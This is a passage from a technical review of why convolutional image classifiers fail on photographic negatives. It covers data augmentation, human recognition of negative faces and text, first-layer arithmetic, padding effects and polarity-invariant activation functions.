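The policies improved accuracy. With only 1,000 street-number images for training, the error rate of a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer, fell from 13.2% to 8.2%. On the full dataset it fell from 1.5% to 1.1%, although another augmentation called Cutout, which greys out a random square, had already brought it down to 1.3%. These gains come from whole policies, so they don't show how much inversion contributed. Cubuk and colleagues also tested only on ordinary images, so the figures don't directly measure accuracy on negatives.

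The reward explains why inversion is so rare in the CIFAR-10 policy. House numbers come in both polarities, so an inverted one resembles images that could appear in the held-out set. CIFAR-10 contains no inverted frogs, and training on them does little to improve accuracy on ordinary frogs. This kind of automatic search can find only invariances that improve accuracy on its held-out images, so if those images all share one polarity, the search can't be expected to prepare a network for the other.

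### Colour augmentation, texture and shape

Milder changes of colour also alter what a network relies on. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet usually follows texture when texture and shape conflict. To test whether this was due to the network or its training, Hermann and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and applied different augmentations to half of the training images. Random colour distortion raised the share of decisions based on shape from 19.5% to 25.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures stayed about the same, at 76.9% compared with 76.6%. Adding random noise to the pixels raised the share to 30.7%, while rotating the images by multiples of 90 degrees had no effect.

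The effects added up, and the share reached 62.2% when colour distortion, blur, noise and less severe cropping were combined, applied more often and used over a training run three times as long. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 71.1%, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Cropping mattered because the standard method cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often removes the object's overall outline. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the apparent differences between people and CNNs may come mainly from the images they see. But their most shape-based network named the correct shape in only 38.3% of the conflicting images, and in many of the others it named neither the shape nor the texture.

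Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, measured the effect of unnatural colours. They swapped the colour channels of test photographs, so that red took the values of green, green those of blue, and blue those of red. This gives a strawberry the wrong colour but keeps its shape and texture. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs, then on recoloured ones.

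| Training | STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | Oxford Flowers (102 species) | CUB-200 (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 70.3% → 52.5% | 92.0% → 9.7% | 61.4% → 6.0% |
| ImageNet first, then the dataset | 88.1% → 73.5% | 97.4% → 56.3% | 77.4% → 17.6% |
| The same, with random colour changes | 88.0% → 80.9% | 97.5% → 76.4% | 75.1% → 34.1% |
| Colour changes and channel swaps first, then ordinary colours | 87.2% → 85.2% | 97.2% → 96.2% | 71.5% → 69.9% |

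Accuracy on the recoloured pictures rose with every step towards more varied training. The benefit of channel swaps lasted through a final stage of training on ordinary colours alone, as it had with the letters and digits. Training on varied colours barely reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures of flowers, but on ordinary pictures of birds the last method scored about six points lower than plain fine-tuning. Plumage colour helps identify a bird's species, so a network that learns to ignore it loses useful information.

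The third row seems to show transfer only to a change similar to those the network saw in training. The random colour changes used in training included shifts of hue, and a cyclic swap of the three channels shifts hue by a third of the colour circle. Negatives are a larger change than swapped channels, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Singh and colleagues used to compare the distributions of pixel values before and after each change. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, and on STL-10 it was 0.1 for swapped channels and 0.3 for negatives. They did not measure accuracy on negatives. They tested only CNNs from 2020 or earlier, mainly ResNet-18 with checks on BagNet-9, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, so their results don't show how more recent models handle recoloured photographs.

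### Why training on one distortion may not protect against another

If a network can handle only the kinds of image changes it was trained on, its developers must anticipate each of them. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested how well training on some distortions carries over to others. The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. They then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on different sets of distorted images, including blurred, rotated, low-contrast and noisy ones.

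A network trained on a single distortion did better on it than human observers. On other distortions, that training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had already reported a preliminary result in the same direction, from networks fine-tuned on uniform noise.

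To test whether training on a single distortion had provided too little variety, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on all the distortions except one of the two noises. These networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image they had trained on, but only about 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the task was possible. The researchers concluded that augmentation with distortions may not be enough, since nobody can train a network on every possible distortion. They also pointed out that people cope well with image changes they have never met before, which is hard to explain if robustness comes from past exposure alone.

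Inversion was not among the distortions. Unlike noise, which comes in endless varieties and hides part of the picture, inversion is a single, reversible change, so training can cover it completely by including negatives. In the left-out-class experiments, a CNN with batch normalisation could then apply what it had learned to classes it had never seen in negative. Geirhos and colleagues tested instead whether training on some distortions helps with a new one. Their result is evidence against the idea that general variety in the training images will produce polarity invariance, as is the digit network that got worse on negatives after training with shifts and reflections.

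Defenders of the narrow-data view can answer that training images need the right kind of variety. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and another group of co-authors trained networks on pictures repainted in the style of other images, which breaks the link between texture and label and leaves shape as the dependable clue. They reported that these networks relied more on shape and also withstood many distortions they had never trained on. Adding one type of noise, by contrast, leaves texture linked to the label and only teaches the network to handle that noise. By the same logic, variety should help with negatives if it breaks the link between polarity and label.

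Larger and broader training sets can also help. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on recoloured flowers from 9.7% to 56.3%, without any artificial colour changes in training. A larger collection could produce such a gain in two ways. It may lead the network to learn features that remain useful under many changes, or it may contain more pictures with unusual colours. If the second explanation is correct, the objection by Geirhos and colleagues still applies, because the network would fail on whatever the collection lacked. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to search the training images for examples of the test condition, which is practical for a dataset like CIFAR-10 but much harder for one gathered from the whole web.

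## The view that inversion is an unfair test

Some researchers doubt that contrast inversion is a fair test, whereas both explanations so far treat a failure on negatives as a defect, either in what a network learned or in the pictures it learned from. Besides outlines, a photograph contains shading that indicates how a surface curves, shadows that indicate where the light comes from, and colour that can distinguish a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Inversion makes all of these clues misleading. If people who know the objects well also do worse on negatives, a network's errors on them are weak evidence that it never learned the objects.

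### Jo and Bengio's objection

Jo and Bengio filtered images instead of inverting them because they wanted people to recognise the altered images almost exactly as well as the originals. Their paper, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, cites four works from 1970 to 1986 as evidence that negatives are harder to recognise. Jo and Bengio wrote about object recognition in general, but at least three of the four works are studies of faces. The objection to inversion therefore depends on whether the findings about faces also apply to other objects.

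They also thought it unfair to compare how well a CNN and a person generalise, because a person has seen objects in a huge range of lighting and viewpoints. This argument is about the network's limited experience, so it would apply even to an altered image that people recognise perfectly.

### Why people find negative faces hard

In *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?*, Phillips (1972) showed 16 students photographs of well-known men. They identified an average of 2.5 out of four faces in ordinary photographs but only 1.1 out of four in negatives. Phillips suspected that the many greys in a face caused the difficulty, since printed words and geometric shapes have few greys or none and are easy to recognise in negative. He therefore also used high-contrast film, which turned every grey either black or white. These two-tone faces were harder to recognise overall, but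 inversion lowered the score by about as much as before, from 1.9 to 0.6, so removing the greys is evidently not enough to make a negative face easy to recognise.

Hayes, Morrone and Burr (1986), in *Recognition of Positive and Negative Bandpass-filtered Images*, filtered photographs of faces to leave only a narrow band of spatial frequencies in each. People found negatives harder to recognise than positives at low frequencies, but not at high ones. The outlines of a negative face therefore seem as useful as those of a positive one, and the difficulty comes from the broad areas of light and dark.

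Those areas depend on both shading and pigmentation (how light or dark the skin and hair are). Bruce and Langton (1994), in *The use of pigmentation and shading information*, tried to separate the two. Sixteen students studied a list of famous names, then had five seconds to name each face. They named 94.6% of the faces in ordinary photographs, 70.4% when the photographs were upside down, and 55.4% in negatives. The researchers then used laser scans of heads, displayed as smooth surfaces with shading but no pigmentation. Inverting the contrast had no reliable effect on how well people identified these, so most of the loss in accuracy on photographic negatives probably came from reversed pigmentation.

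Shading can matter too. In *Lighting direction affects recognition of untextured faces in photographic positive and negative*, Liu, Collin and colleagues also used laser scans of faces without pigmentation and asked people whether two faces were the same. People did better with positives than with negatives when the light came from 60 degrees above.

Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, proposed a simpler cause. In nearly all lighting, the area around the eyes is darker than the forehead and cheeks, and a negative reverses this relation. They tested full negatives of celebrity faces, negatives with the eye region left unchanged, and normal eyes on a blank head shape, showing each kind of image to a different group of five people. The groups recognised 54.35% of the familiar faces in full negatives, 92.32% when the eye region was normal,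 and 13.37% from the eyes alone on the blank head. Restoring the mouth instead gave no significant benefit. Even with normal eyes, most of each negative still had reversed shading and pigmentation, so a few contrast relations around the eyes seem to account for much of the difficulty. The same idea explains a finding by Liu's group, cited by Gilad and colleagues, that people recognise faces lit from below more easily in negative. Light from below makes the eye region brighter than its surroundings, and inversion makes it darker again.

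These results support the critics' point that a large loss does not prove that a person or a network has failed to learn a category. People have learned what faces look like, yet they can lose about 40 percentage points on negatives. But "destroys information" is too strong a description of inversion, which is reversible. Gilad and colleagues note that a negative is, in principle, exactly as informative as its original. People seem to have trouble with negatives because they rely on a regularity of ordinary faces that inversion reverses. Proponents of the surface-statistics view criticize networks for something similar, although the darkness of the eye region is also a real property of faces.

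The evidence on other objects is mixed. Nederhouser, Mangini and Biederman, in *Recognition of non face objects, designed to require the same stimulus processing*, reported only minimal effects of contrast polarity. They also cited earlier work in which people matched chairs without the difficulty found for faces, even though the chairs were as similar to one another as the faces were on a measure of image similarity. But Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005), in *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, found that inversion made it harder to match both faces and Greebles, a set of invented objects, especially when the surfaces had pigmentation. Faces are probably an extreme case, but inversion can make other objects harder to match too.

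### The traffic-sign test

The best-known evidence that people can recognise negative images comes from Hosseini and colleagues, who asked ten people to classify images of German traffic signs. The participants had a reference picture for each class and did not know that some of the images would be negatives. Their accuracy fell from 98.48% to 97.31% in colour and from 98.00% to 96.41% in greyscale, whereas the CNN's accuracy fell by about 86 percentage points in both.

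Ten people are enough to show a difference of that size between people and the network, but too few to measure the small human loss precisely. Hosseini and colleagues do not say how many images each person sorted. If the group made 1,000 independent judgements on each kind of image, the standard error of the difference for colour images would be about 0.6 percentage points, so the observed drop of 1.17 points would be less than two standard errors from zero. The data would then be compatible with no loss or with a loss of about two points.

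The closed list of classes also made the task easier than free naming. Hosseini and colleagues point out that participants had to decide which class an image belonged to, not what it represented. They give the example of made-up signs shaped like a diamond, an inverted triangle and an octagon. These look unlike any real sign, but people can classify each one because only one class has that shape. The CNN also chose from a closed list, but it had no reference pictures. People could compare an unfamiliar image directly with an example of each class, while the network had to rely on what it had learned in training. However, that training included tens of thousands of labelled signs.

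Negative images can be hard to identify even when people know the possible answers. Bruce and Langton's students knew which celebrities to expect but named only 55.4% of the negative faces. They had names instead of reference pictures, and a time limit, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the traffic-sign test. But the kind of image must also matter. Traffic signs are flat, with bold shapes and symbols that need no shading, and the greyscale results show that people could identify them without colour. The traffic-sign test is good evidence that inversion preserves a sign's label, but it provides little evidence about shaded animals or vehicles. Hosseini and colleagues did not report a human test on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

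### People and networks on the same faces

A fairer comparison gives people and networks the same difficult images and measures how much worse each performs. Zhao, Parde and Tong did this in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness* (2025), using photographs of ten celebrities. They blurred the photographs or reduced them to two tones, and made a negative of each version. People and two older CNN designs, AlexNet and VGG19, then named the faces. Both networks had been trained on FaceScrub, a database of face photographs.

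| Images | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred greyscale | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred greyscale, negative | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, negative | 53.1% | 18.0% |

The first two rows are the most informative because people and networks started with almost the same accuracy. Inversion lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points and the networks' by 72. People's difficulty with negative faces therefore explains only part of the networks' loss. This weakens the unfair-test view even for faces, the kind of image that best supports it.

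The two-tone results are harder to interpret because the networks were much less accurate than people before inversion. Inversion reduced people's accuracy by 23 points and the networks' by about 20, but people kept about 70% of their accuracy on positives and the networks about 48%. Comparing only the percentage-point drops would wrongly suggest that the networks were slightly more robust.

The study is a conference poster by an undergraduate, and its abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the spread of their scores. No full paper seems to have followed. The poster's figures are a useful indication, but they don't establish the size of the gap, and they come from two network designs of the early 2010s.

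### Text has no shading to reverse

Letters lack most of what makes faces hard to recognise in negative. They have no cheeks or shadows, and no features that are always darker than their surroundings, because people also read white letters on road signs, blackboards and screens. Phillips's two-tone faces show why the absence of greys is not the deciding factor. Their black areas still represented hair, shadows and eyes, so inversion turned dark hair into light hair, whereas the dark areas in text are just the letters.

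Reading experiments support this distinction. In *Psychophysics of reading--I. Normal vision* (1985), Legge, Pelli and colleagues measured how fast people with normal vision could read text moving across a television screen. Black-on-white and white-on-black text gave the same results. In *Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision* (1987), Legge, Rubin and Luebker measured top speeds of about 350 words a minute and again found very similar results for both polarities. Even a tenfold reduction in contrast slowed reading by less than a factor of two for letters one degree high.

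Later researchers often found an advantage for dark text on a light background. *The effect of pupil size and peripheral brightness* describes proofreading experiments in which people read faster and spotted more misspelled words in dark text. One proposed cause is that a bright background makes the pupil smaller, which sharpens the image on the retina. If so, the advantage comes from the optics of the eye, not the identity of the letters, and would not carry over to a network, because the image file it receives is equally sharp in either polarity.

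The direction of the effect can also depend on the reader. In *Visual rehabilitation of patients with corneal diseases*, patients with severe visual impairment read significantly faster with a black background, while those with moderate impairment showed no difference. People with corneal disease often suffer badly from glare, so this result also fits an explanation based on the eye.

Coloured text needs a separate check. In *Examination of distraction and discomfort caused by using glare monitors*, 18 people rated six combinations of text and background colour, giving higher numbers to text that was harder to read. If the colours were pure, the combinations form three pairs of negatives.

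| Text | Illegibility rating on a glossy monitor | Negative of that text | Illegibility rating on a glossy monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 1.94 | White on black | 1.67 |
| Blue on white | 2.50 | Yellow on black | 2.50 |
| Yellow on white | 6.89 | Blue on black | 3.89 |

The difference in the first pair was not statistically significant, and the average ratings in the second were identical. But yellow on white was much harder to read than its negative. The eye is more sensitive to some colours and brightness levels than to others, so the same numerical difference between text and background can be hard to see in one version and fairly clear in the other.

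The objection that inversion removes information or makes it misleading largely fails for ordinary black-and-white text, because the words and their labels stay the same and people read both versions at similar speeds. An OCR error on light text against a dark background therefore needs another explanation. Jo and Bengio's point about experience still holds, since adults have read light text for years. Their skill shows that the task is possible, but not that a network trained only on dark text should manage it without practice.

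### When inversion preserves the label

A test on negatives can fairly count a changed answer as an error if it meets four conditions.

- The classes differ in shape or layout, and no two of them differ only in colour or in being light or dark. Letters meet this condition, but the pieces in a chess diagram do not, because a white pawn can become a black one. Logos are another difficult case, since *Color adjustment of brand logos for dark mode display* notes that a single colour can be tied directly to a brand's identity.
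- People don't need normal shading or pigmentation to tell the classes apart. Faces fail this condition, even in two tones.
- The figure remains clearly visible after inversion, and the experimenter inverts it together with its background. *Blindness to Curvature and Blindness to Illusory Curvature* cites evidence that changes of polarity from one letter to the next don't affect legibility, but suggests that changes along the outline of a single letter may harm it.
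- People have labelled the same negatives in a comparable task, so that researchers can compare the network's loss with theirs. This matters most for images that fail one of the other conditions, such as faces.

Traffic signs meet all four conditions reasonably well. MNIST digits meet the first three, and the reading experiments make it very unlikely that people would struggle with inverted digits. CIFAR-10 is less certain, because its small photographs show shaded animals and vehicles, and people may also lose some accuracy on their negatives. Hosseini and colleagues measured a loss of 36 to 40 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Part of that loss could arise because the negatives are harder for anyone to recognise, and only a human test on the same images could show how much.

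## What inversion does to the signals inside a convolutional network

People are very unlikely to struggle with negatives of plain digits, so when a network misreads them, the cause must lie in how it processes the image. Inversion reverses the sign of the first layer's response to each edge and shifts the overall brightness. A standard CNN has nothing built in that cancels either change, but it can learn to, so whether it fails depends largely on training. In the 2018 experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, one small architecture did very well or very badly on negative digits, depending only on its training images and their labels.

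### One filter on an edge and its negative

Let x be a small patch of an image, w the weights of a filter, and b its bias, a learned constant that the network adds to each sum. The filter's response to the patch is w·x + b. Its response to the same patch in the negative is

```
w·(1 − x) + b = Σw − w·x + b
```

where Σw is the sum of the filter's weights. The part that depends on the picture, w·x, changes sign, and the response also shifts by the constant Σw.

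Take the filter (−1, 0, 1) with no bias, and a patch (0, 0, 1) that goes from dark to light:

```
ordinary patch (0, 0, 1):   (−1)·0 + 0·0 + 1·1 =  1   →  ReLU  →  1
negative patch (1, 1, 0):   (−1)·1 + 0·1 + 1·0 = −1   →  ReLU  →  0
```

The weights add up to zero, so inversion changes only the sign of the response. The next layer could still detect the edge from a response of −1, but ReLU turns it into 0, which is also the response to a blank patch. For edges that go from light to dark, the filter gives no output in the original and a positive output in the negative. On a light vertical pen stroke, this filter marks the left side in the original and the right side in the negative.

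If a filter's weights do not add up to zero, its output also depends on brightness. The weights of the filter (−1, 0, 2), for example, add up to 1. The table compares the outputs of the two filters after ReLU.

| Patch in the ordinary image | (−1, 0, 1): ordinary → negative | (−1, 0, 2): ordinary → negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dark to light (0, 0, 1) | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Light to dark (1, 0, 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |
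| Blank dark background (0, 0, 0) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The second filter gives no output on the blank background of an ordinary digit, but it responds everywhere on the background of the negative. Later layers then receive a strong signal from areas that gave none throughout training.

In a single-layer classifier, the same formula applies to the class scores, as in the calculation with 3s and 8s. Inversion flips the sign of every score and adds a constant, so the correct class, which usually had the highest score, loses the most. This fits a result from Hosseini and colleagues, whose single-layer classifier, trained on ordinary digits, scored 0% on negatives. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 8%, also below the 10% expected from guessing.

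### How far the brightness moves

Many training programs standardise images before the first layer by subtracting the mean of the training pixels and dividing by their standard deviation. For MNIST, on the 0–1 scale, the mean is 0.1307 and the standard deviation is 0.3081. The program applies the same two constants to test images, including negatives:

```
z = (x − 0.1307) / 0.3081

                  ordinary image           negative
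background        x = 0       z = −0.42    x = 1       z =  2.82
pen stroke        x = 1       z =  2.82    x = 0       z = −0.42
average pixel     x = 0.1307  z =  0       x = 0.8693  z =  2.40
```

Inversion changes each standardised value z to 2.40 − z, so a filter's response changes from w·z + b to 2.40·Σw − w·z + b. If the filter's weights sum to 1 and its bias is zero, its response to a uniform area equals the value of that area. Its response to the background of an ordinary digit is therefore −0.42, which ReLU sets to zero, but inversion raises that response to 2.82, the same as inside a thick pen stroke on an ordinary digit.

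This shift is present before standardising, which only expresses the rise in average brightness, from 0.13 to 0.87, in units of the standard deviation. The shift equals (1 − 2 × mean) / standard deviation, so it is near zero for pictures that average close to middle grey and large for digits and pages of text, which are mostly background.

Batch normalisation can remove the shift if it uses the mean of the current batch and every image in that batch is a negative. The constant shift is then part of the mean, so subtracting the mean cancels it and leaves only the change of sign. In normal use, a trained network instead subtracts averages stored during training, and the shift remains. Batch normalisation improved accuracy on negatives in the 2018 experiments, but those experiments did not separate its effect on brightness from its other effects on training.

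Some programs "invert" an image by changing x to −x instead of 1 − x. The first-layer response is then −w·x + b, without the Σw term. The two operations are identical if pixels are scaled from −1 to 1, because 2(1 − x) − 1 = −(2x − 1). On the 0–1 scale, a digit with strokes of 1 on a background of 0 gets strokes of 0 on a background of 1 under 1 − x, but strokes of −1 on a background of 0 under −x. The two can give very different results, as they did in the informal rerun of the digit test.

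### A false edge around a white page

A filter placed at the edge of an image extends beyond it, so many CNNs add a border of zeros, called zero padding, which also keeps the feature map the same size as the image. On the 0–1 scale zero is black, so zero padding puts a black frame around a white page. When the filter (−1, 0, 1) is centred on the first pixel of a row, it covers the values (0, 1, 1) and gives a response of 1, as if the page had a dark-to-light edge there.

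An ordinary MNIST digit has a background of 0, the same value as the padding, so inverting the digit creates the frame. After standardisation, zero stands for average brightness instead of black. The ordinary background then lies 0.42 below the padding and the inverted background 2.82 above it, so inversion makes the false edge almost seven times as strong and reverses its polarity. If a network is trained on white pages with pixels from 0 to 1, the frame is present throughout training, and inverting a page removes it.

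The area affected by padding grows with each layer. In a 28 × 28 image, a 3 × 3 filter overlaps the padding at 108 of 784 positions. After a second such layer, the padding has influenced 208 positions. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) found that zero padding raised the error rate at the image edges by as much as 35% in U-Net, a CNN that labels every pixel. The size of the effect depends on the image statistics.

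Padding also gives a network information about position. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small read-out module to predict each pixel's position in the image from the features of trained networks. They tested it on plain black and white images, which contain no clues to position. With ResNet-152 features, the predicted horizontal positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones on both colours. With VGG16 features, the correlation was 0.75 on black and 0.87 on white. Without a trained network in front of it, the module scored zero. The position information became stronger in deeper layers, and the researchers traced it mainly to zero padding. The features inside a padded CNN therefore vary with position even when the page is blank.

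Other kinds of padding reduce these effects. Mirror padding fills the border with a reflection of the image, so a white page gets a white border. Circular padding wraps the image around. *Mind the Pad* (2020) found, in averaged feature maps from a ResNet-18, that zero padding caused line-shaped artefacts to build up in deeper layers, and that mirror and circular padding largely prevented them. *Partial Convolution based Padding* (2018) reports better accuracy and faster training with a method that leaves out the padded positions and rescales the remaining sum. None of these studies tested negatives, so the share of the accuracy loss that comes from padding is unknown.

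### Why pairs of opposite filters can help

ReLU discards half of each filter's possible responses, but a second filter with the opposite weights can supply the missing half:

| Patch | (−1, 0, 1) after ReLU | (1, 0, −1) after ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edge (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its negative (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Inversion swaps the two filters' outputs. If a unit in the next layer weights both outputs equally, it receives the same total for an edge and its negative, so it can detect the edge whichever side is darker. The swap is exact if the second filter's bias equals the first filter's bias plus Σw, the sum of the first filter's weights. Filters whose weights add up to zero, like these two, therefore need equal biases.

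Mathematicians call this behaviour equivariance. A function f is equivariant if changing its input in a given way changes its output in a matching way, written f(g·x) = g·f(x). Here g inverts the image on the left-hand side and swaps the paired outputs on the right. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that a network that is equivariant as a whole can be rewritten so that each layer is also equivariant, without changing what the network computes. The proof requires the parameters to be identifiable, which roughly means that the network's function determines them up to known symmetries. If a CNN with identifiable parameters gave every image and its negative the same scores, we would expect its layers to have some orderly structure, such as pairs of channels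 that swap when the image is inverted. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training will produce such a network.

Opposite pairs of filters appear without anyone designing them. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Shang, Sohn and colleagues looked for them in AlexNet, an early CNN trained on ImageNet. They matched each filter with the one most opposed to it, using a similarity score that is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated filters. These scores were clearly more negative than for random filters in the first layer, and moved gradually towards zero in deeper layers.

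Shang and colleagues suspected that the network learned pairs of opposed filters to make up for the negative responses that ReLU discards. They replaced ReLU with concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which outputs both the positive part of a response and the positive part of its opposite, so one filter can replace a pair. When they trained with CReLU in the first four layers, the filters in those layers were no more opposed than random ones. The pairs disappeared once CReLU made them unnecessary, which is good evidence for their explanation.

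Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found related patterns in InceptionV1, another CNN trained on ImageNet. Its early layers contain colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as rotating the unit by 180 degrees, so a unit's rotated copy detects the same contrast with the hues reversed. Line detectors in later layers combine these units. A horizontal line detector receives positive input from horizontal contrasts of all hues and negative input from vertical ones, so it responds to lines in many colour combinations. But some families of units are missing some transformed copies, and the researchers did not test the network on negative images.

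A network can also have both halves of a pair, which would let it ignore polarity, and still learn to treat them differently. In a CReLU network trained on ImageNet, Shang and colleagues compared the weights the next layer gave to the positive and negative outputs of the same filter. A correlation of 1 would mean the next layer treated both polarities alike. The average was 0.37 after the first layer and 0.13 after the seventh.

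### The same architecture with different training

ReLU alone does not cause the failure, because some networks with ReLU do not fail on negatives. *PowerLinear Activation Functions with application to the first layer of CNNs* (Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi, 2021) shows this by comparing two ResNet-18 networks with ReLU in every layer, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on greyscale street numbers from SVHN.

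| Training and test images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.52% | 11.36% |
| Greyscale street numbers | 94.51% | 92.92% |

The loss was 88 percentage points on one dataset and less than 2 on the other. Street numbers include both dark digits on light backgrounds and light digits on dark ones. The researchers say dark digits are much more common, so the two polarities evidently don't have to be equally frequent for a network to handle both. Photographed digits also vary in lighting, colour and typeface, so these results can't separate the effect of polarity from that of general variety. They do show that a standard CNN with ReLU can handle negatives well without a special design or negatives added to the training data.

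Hosseini and colleagues looked at where in a network the invariance arises. They ran an ordinary 9 and a negative 9 through two copies of their small VGG-style network and compared the outputs of the second convolutional layer. The copy trained only on ordinary digits produced different outputs for the two images. The other copy had also been trained on negatives of the digits 0 to 8, and its outputs for the two 9s were much the same, although its training had included no negative 9s. Its first two layers had already removed most of the difference in polarity, as paired filters would. The comparison was only visual and covered a single digit and the five most active of 16 feature maps.

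Architecture still affects how far such learning extends. The CNN with batch normalisation could apply it to a digit whose negatives were left out of training, but the fully connected networks could not. A likely reason is that a CNN applies each filter at every position, so an edge detector learned from one digit also works on the edges of another.

### The kernel-saturation hypothesis

In *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images*, Gowdra, Sinha and MacDonell (2020) argued that negatives counteract saturation in a network's filters, also known as kernels. A filter saturates when the updates to its weights become so small that training stops making progress. In their account, negatives force larger and more varied updates because they have the same structure as ordinary images but different pixel values.

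They trained ResNet-50 networks on STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 pixel photographs in ten classes. Each network was trained for 500 passes on ordinary images, on ordinary images together with their negatives, or on negatives alone. They then tested every network on ordinary images only.

| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.41% | 80.65% | 56.08% |
| Ordinary and negative | 99.35% | 83.81% | 63.06% |
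| Negative only | 33.95% | 43.73% | 27.96% |

Adding negatives raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 7.0 for STL-10. Both differences were statistically significant, though each is based on three runs.

The evidence for saturation as the cause is weak. Gowdra and colleagues inferred it from pictures of the first layer's weights and did not measure the size of the updates. They also wrote that the error on a negative is the reciprocal of the error on its original, but the first-layer formula does not imply this. A simpler explanation is that adding the negatives doubled the number of training images and, with a fixed batch size, the number of updates in each pass. The networks had no other augmentation, and their 80.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far below the roughly 95% that Jo and Bengio's ResNets reached, so almost any reasonable augmentation might have helped.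 To test the saturation hypothesis, researchers would have to compare negatives with another augmentation that adds the same number of images, such as mirrored copies, and measure the updates directly.

In the last row of the table, a ResNet-50 trained only on negative digits scored 33.95% on ordinary ones, close to the 34.65% that LeNet-5 scored in the opposite direction. The similar scores fit the arithmetic. Inverting a negative gives back the original, and the first-layer formula is the same both ways, so neither polarity is inherently harder for a CNN. The closeness is partly luck, though, because the networks differ and the row comes from single runs.

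### Designs that keep or discard polarity

Designers can choose which function to apply to a response after the first layer. The table shows what five such functions do to responses of 1 and −1, which the filter (−1, 0, 1) gives for an edge and its negative.

| Function | Output for 1 | Output for −1 | Effect on polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | Passes one polarity only |
| Leaky ReLU, with a slope of 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 | Keeps a weak trace of the other polarity |
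| CReLU | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Keeps both polarities, in separate outputs |
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | Discards polarity |
| EvenPowLin, order 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Discards polarity |

Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi introduced an activation function called EvenPowLin. At order 2, it equals x²/2 between −1 and 1, and |x| − 1/2 outside that range. They used it only after the first layer of a ResNet-18, kept ReLU everywhere else, and trained the network on ordinary images. It scored 99.48% on both ordinary MNIST digits and their negatives, while the version with ReLU throughout scored 11.36% on the negatives. For greyscale street numbers, the paper's results table gives 94.12% on both, although its text gives 94.51%.

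The scores match exactly because, after EvenPowLin, the network processes identical numbers for an image and its negative. The researchers scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so inversion changes only the sign of each pixel. Every first-layer response then changes sign too, and EvenPowLin gives the same output for a number and its opposite. Zero padding doesn't change this, because zero is its own opposite. But the match is guaranteed only if the network adds no constant before EvenPowLin. The guarantee would also fail with the usual MNIST standardisation, which adds the shift of 2.40.

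The change made little difference to accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy went from 99.56% to 99.52% on MNIST, from 95.55% to 95.71% on colour street numbers and from 85.07% to 84.47% on CIFAR-10. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

A network of this kind gives the same output for any image and its negative, even when they should have different labels. It also discards more information than invariance to full negatives requires, because the function removes the sign separately at every position. A single response then doesn't show whether an edge goes from dark to light or from light to dark, so the next layer has less information about shading.

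Shang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network can lose by discarding polarity on ImageNet, where polarity is sometimes informative. They replaced ReLU in the early layers of a CNN with either the absolute value, which discards polarity, or CReLU, which keeps it. With ReLU throughout, the error rate was 41.81%.

| Layers changed | Errors with absolute value | Errors with CReLU | Difference |
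|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 41.12% | 39.82% | 1.30 points |
| First 7 | 42.36% | 39.97% | 2.39 points |
| First 9 | 43.33% | 40.15% | 3.18 points |

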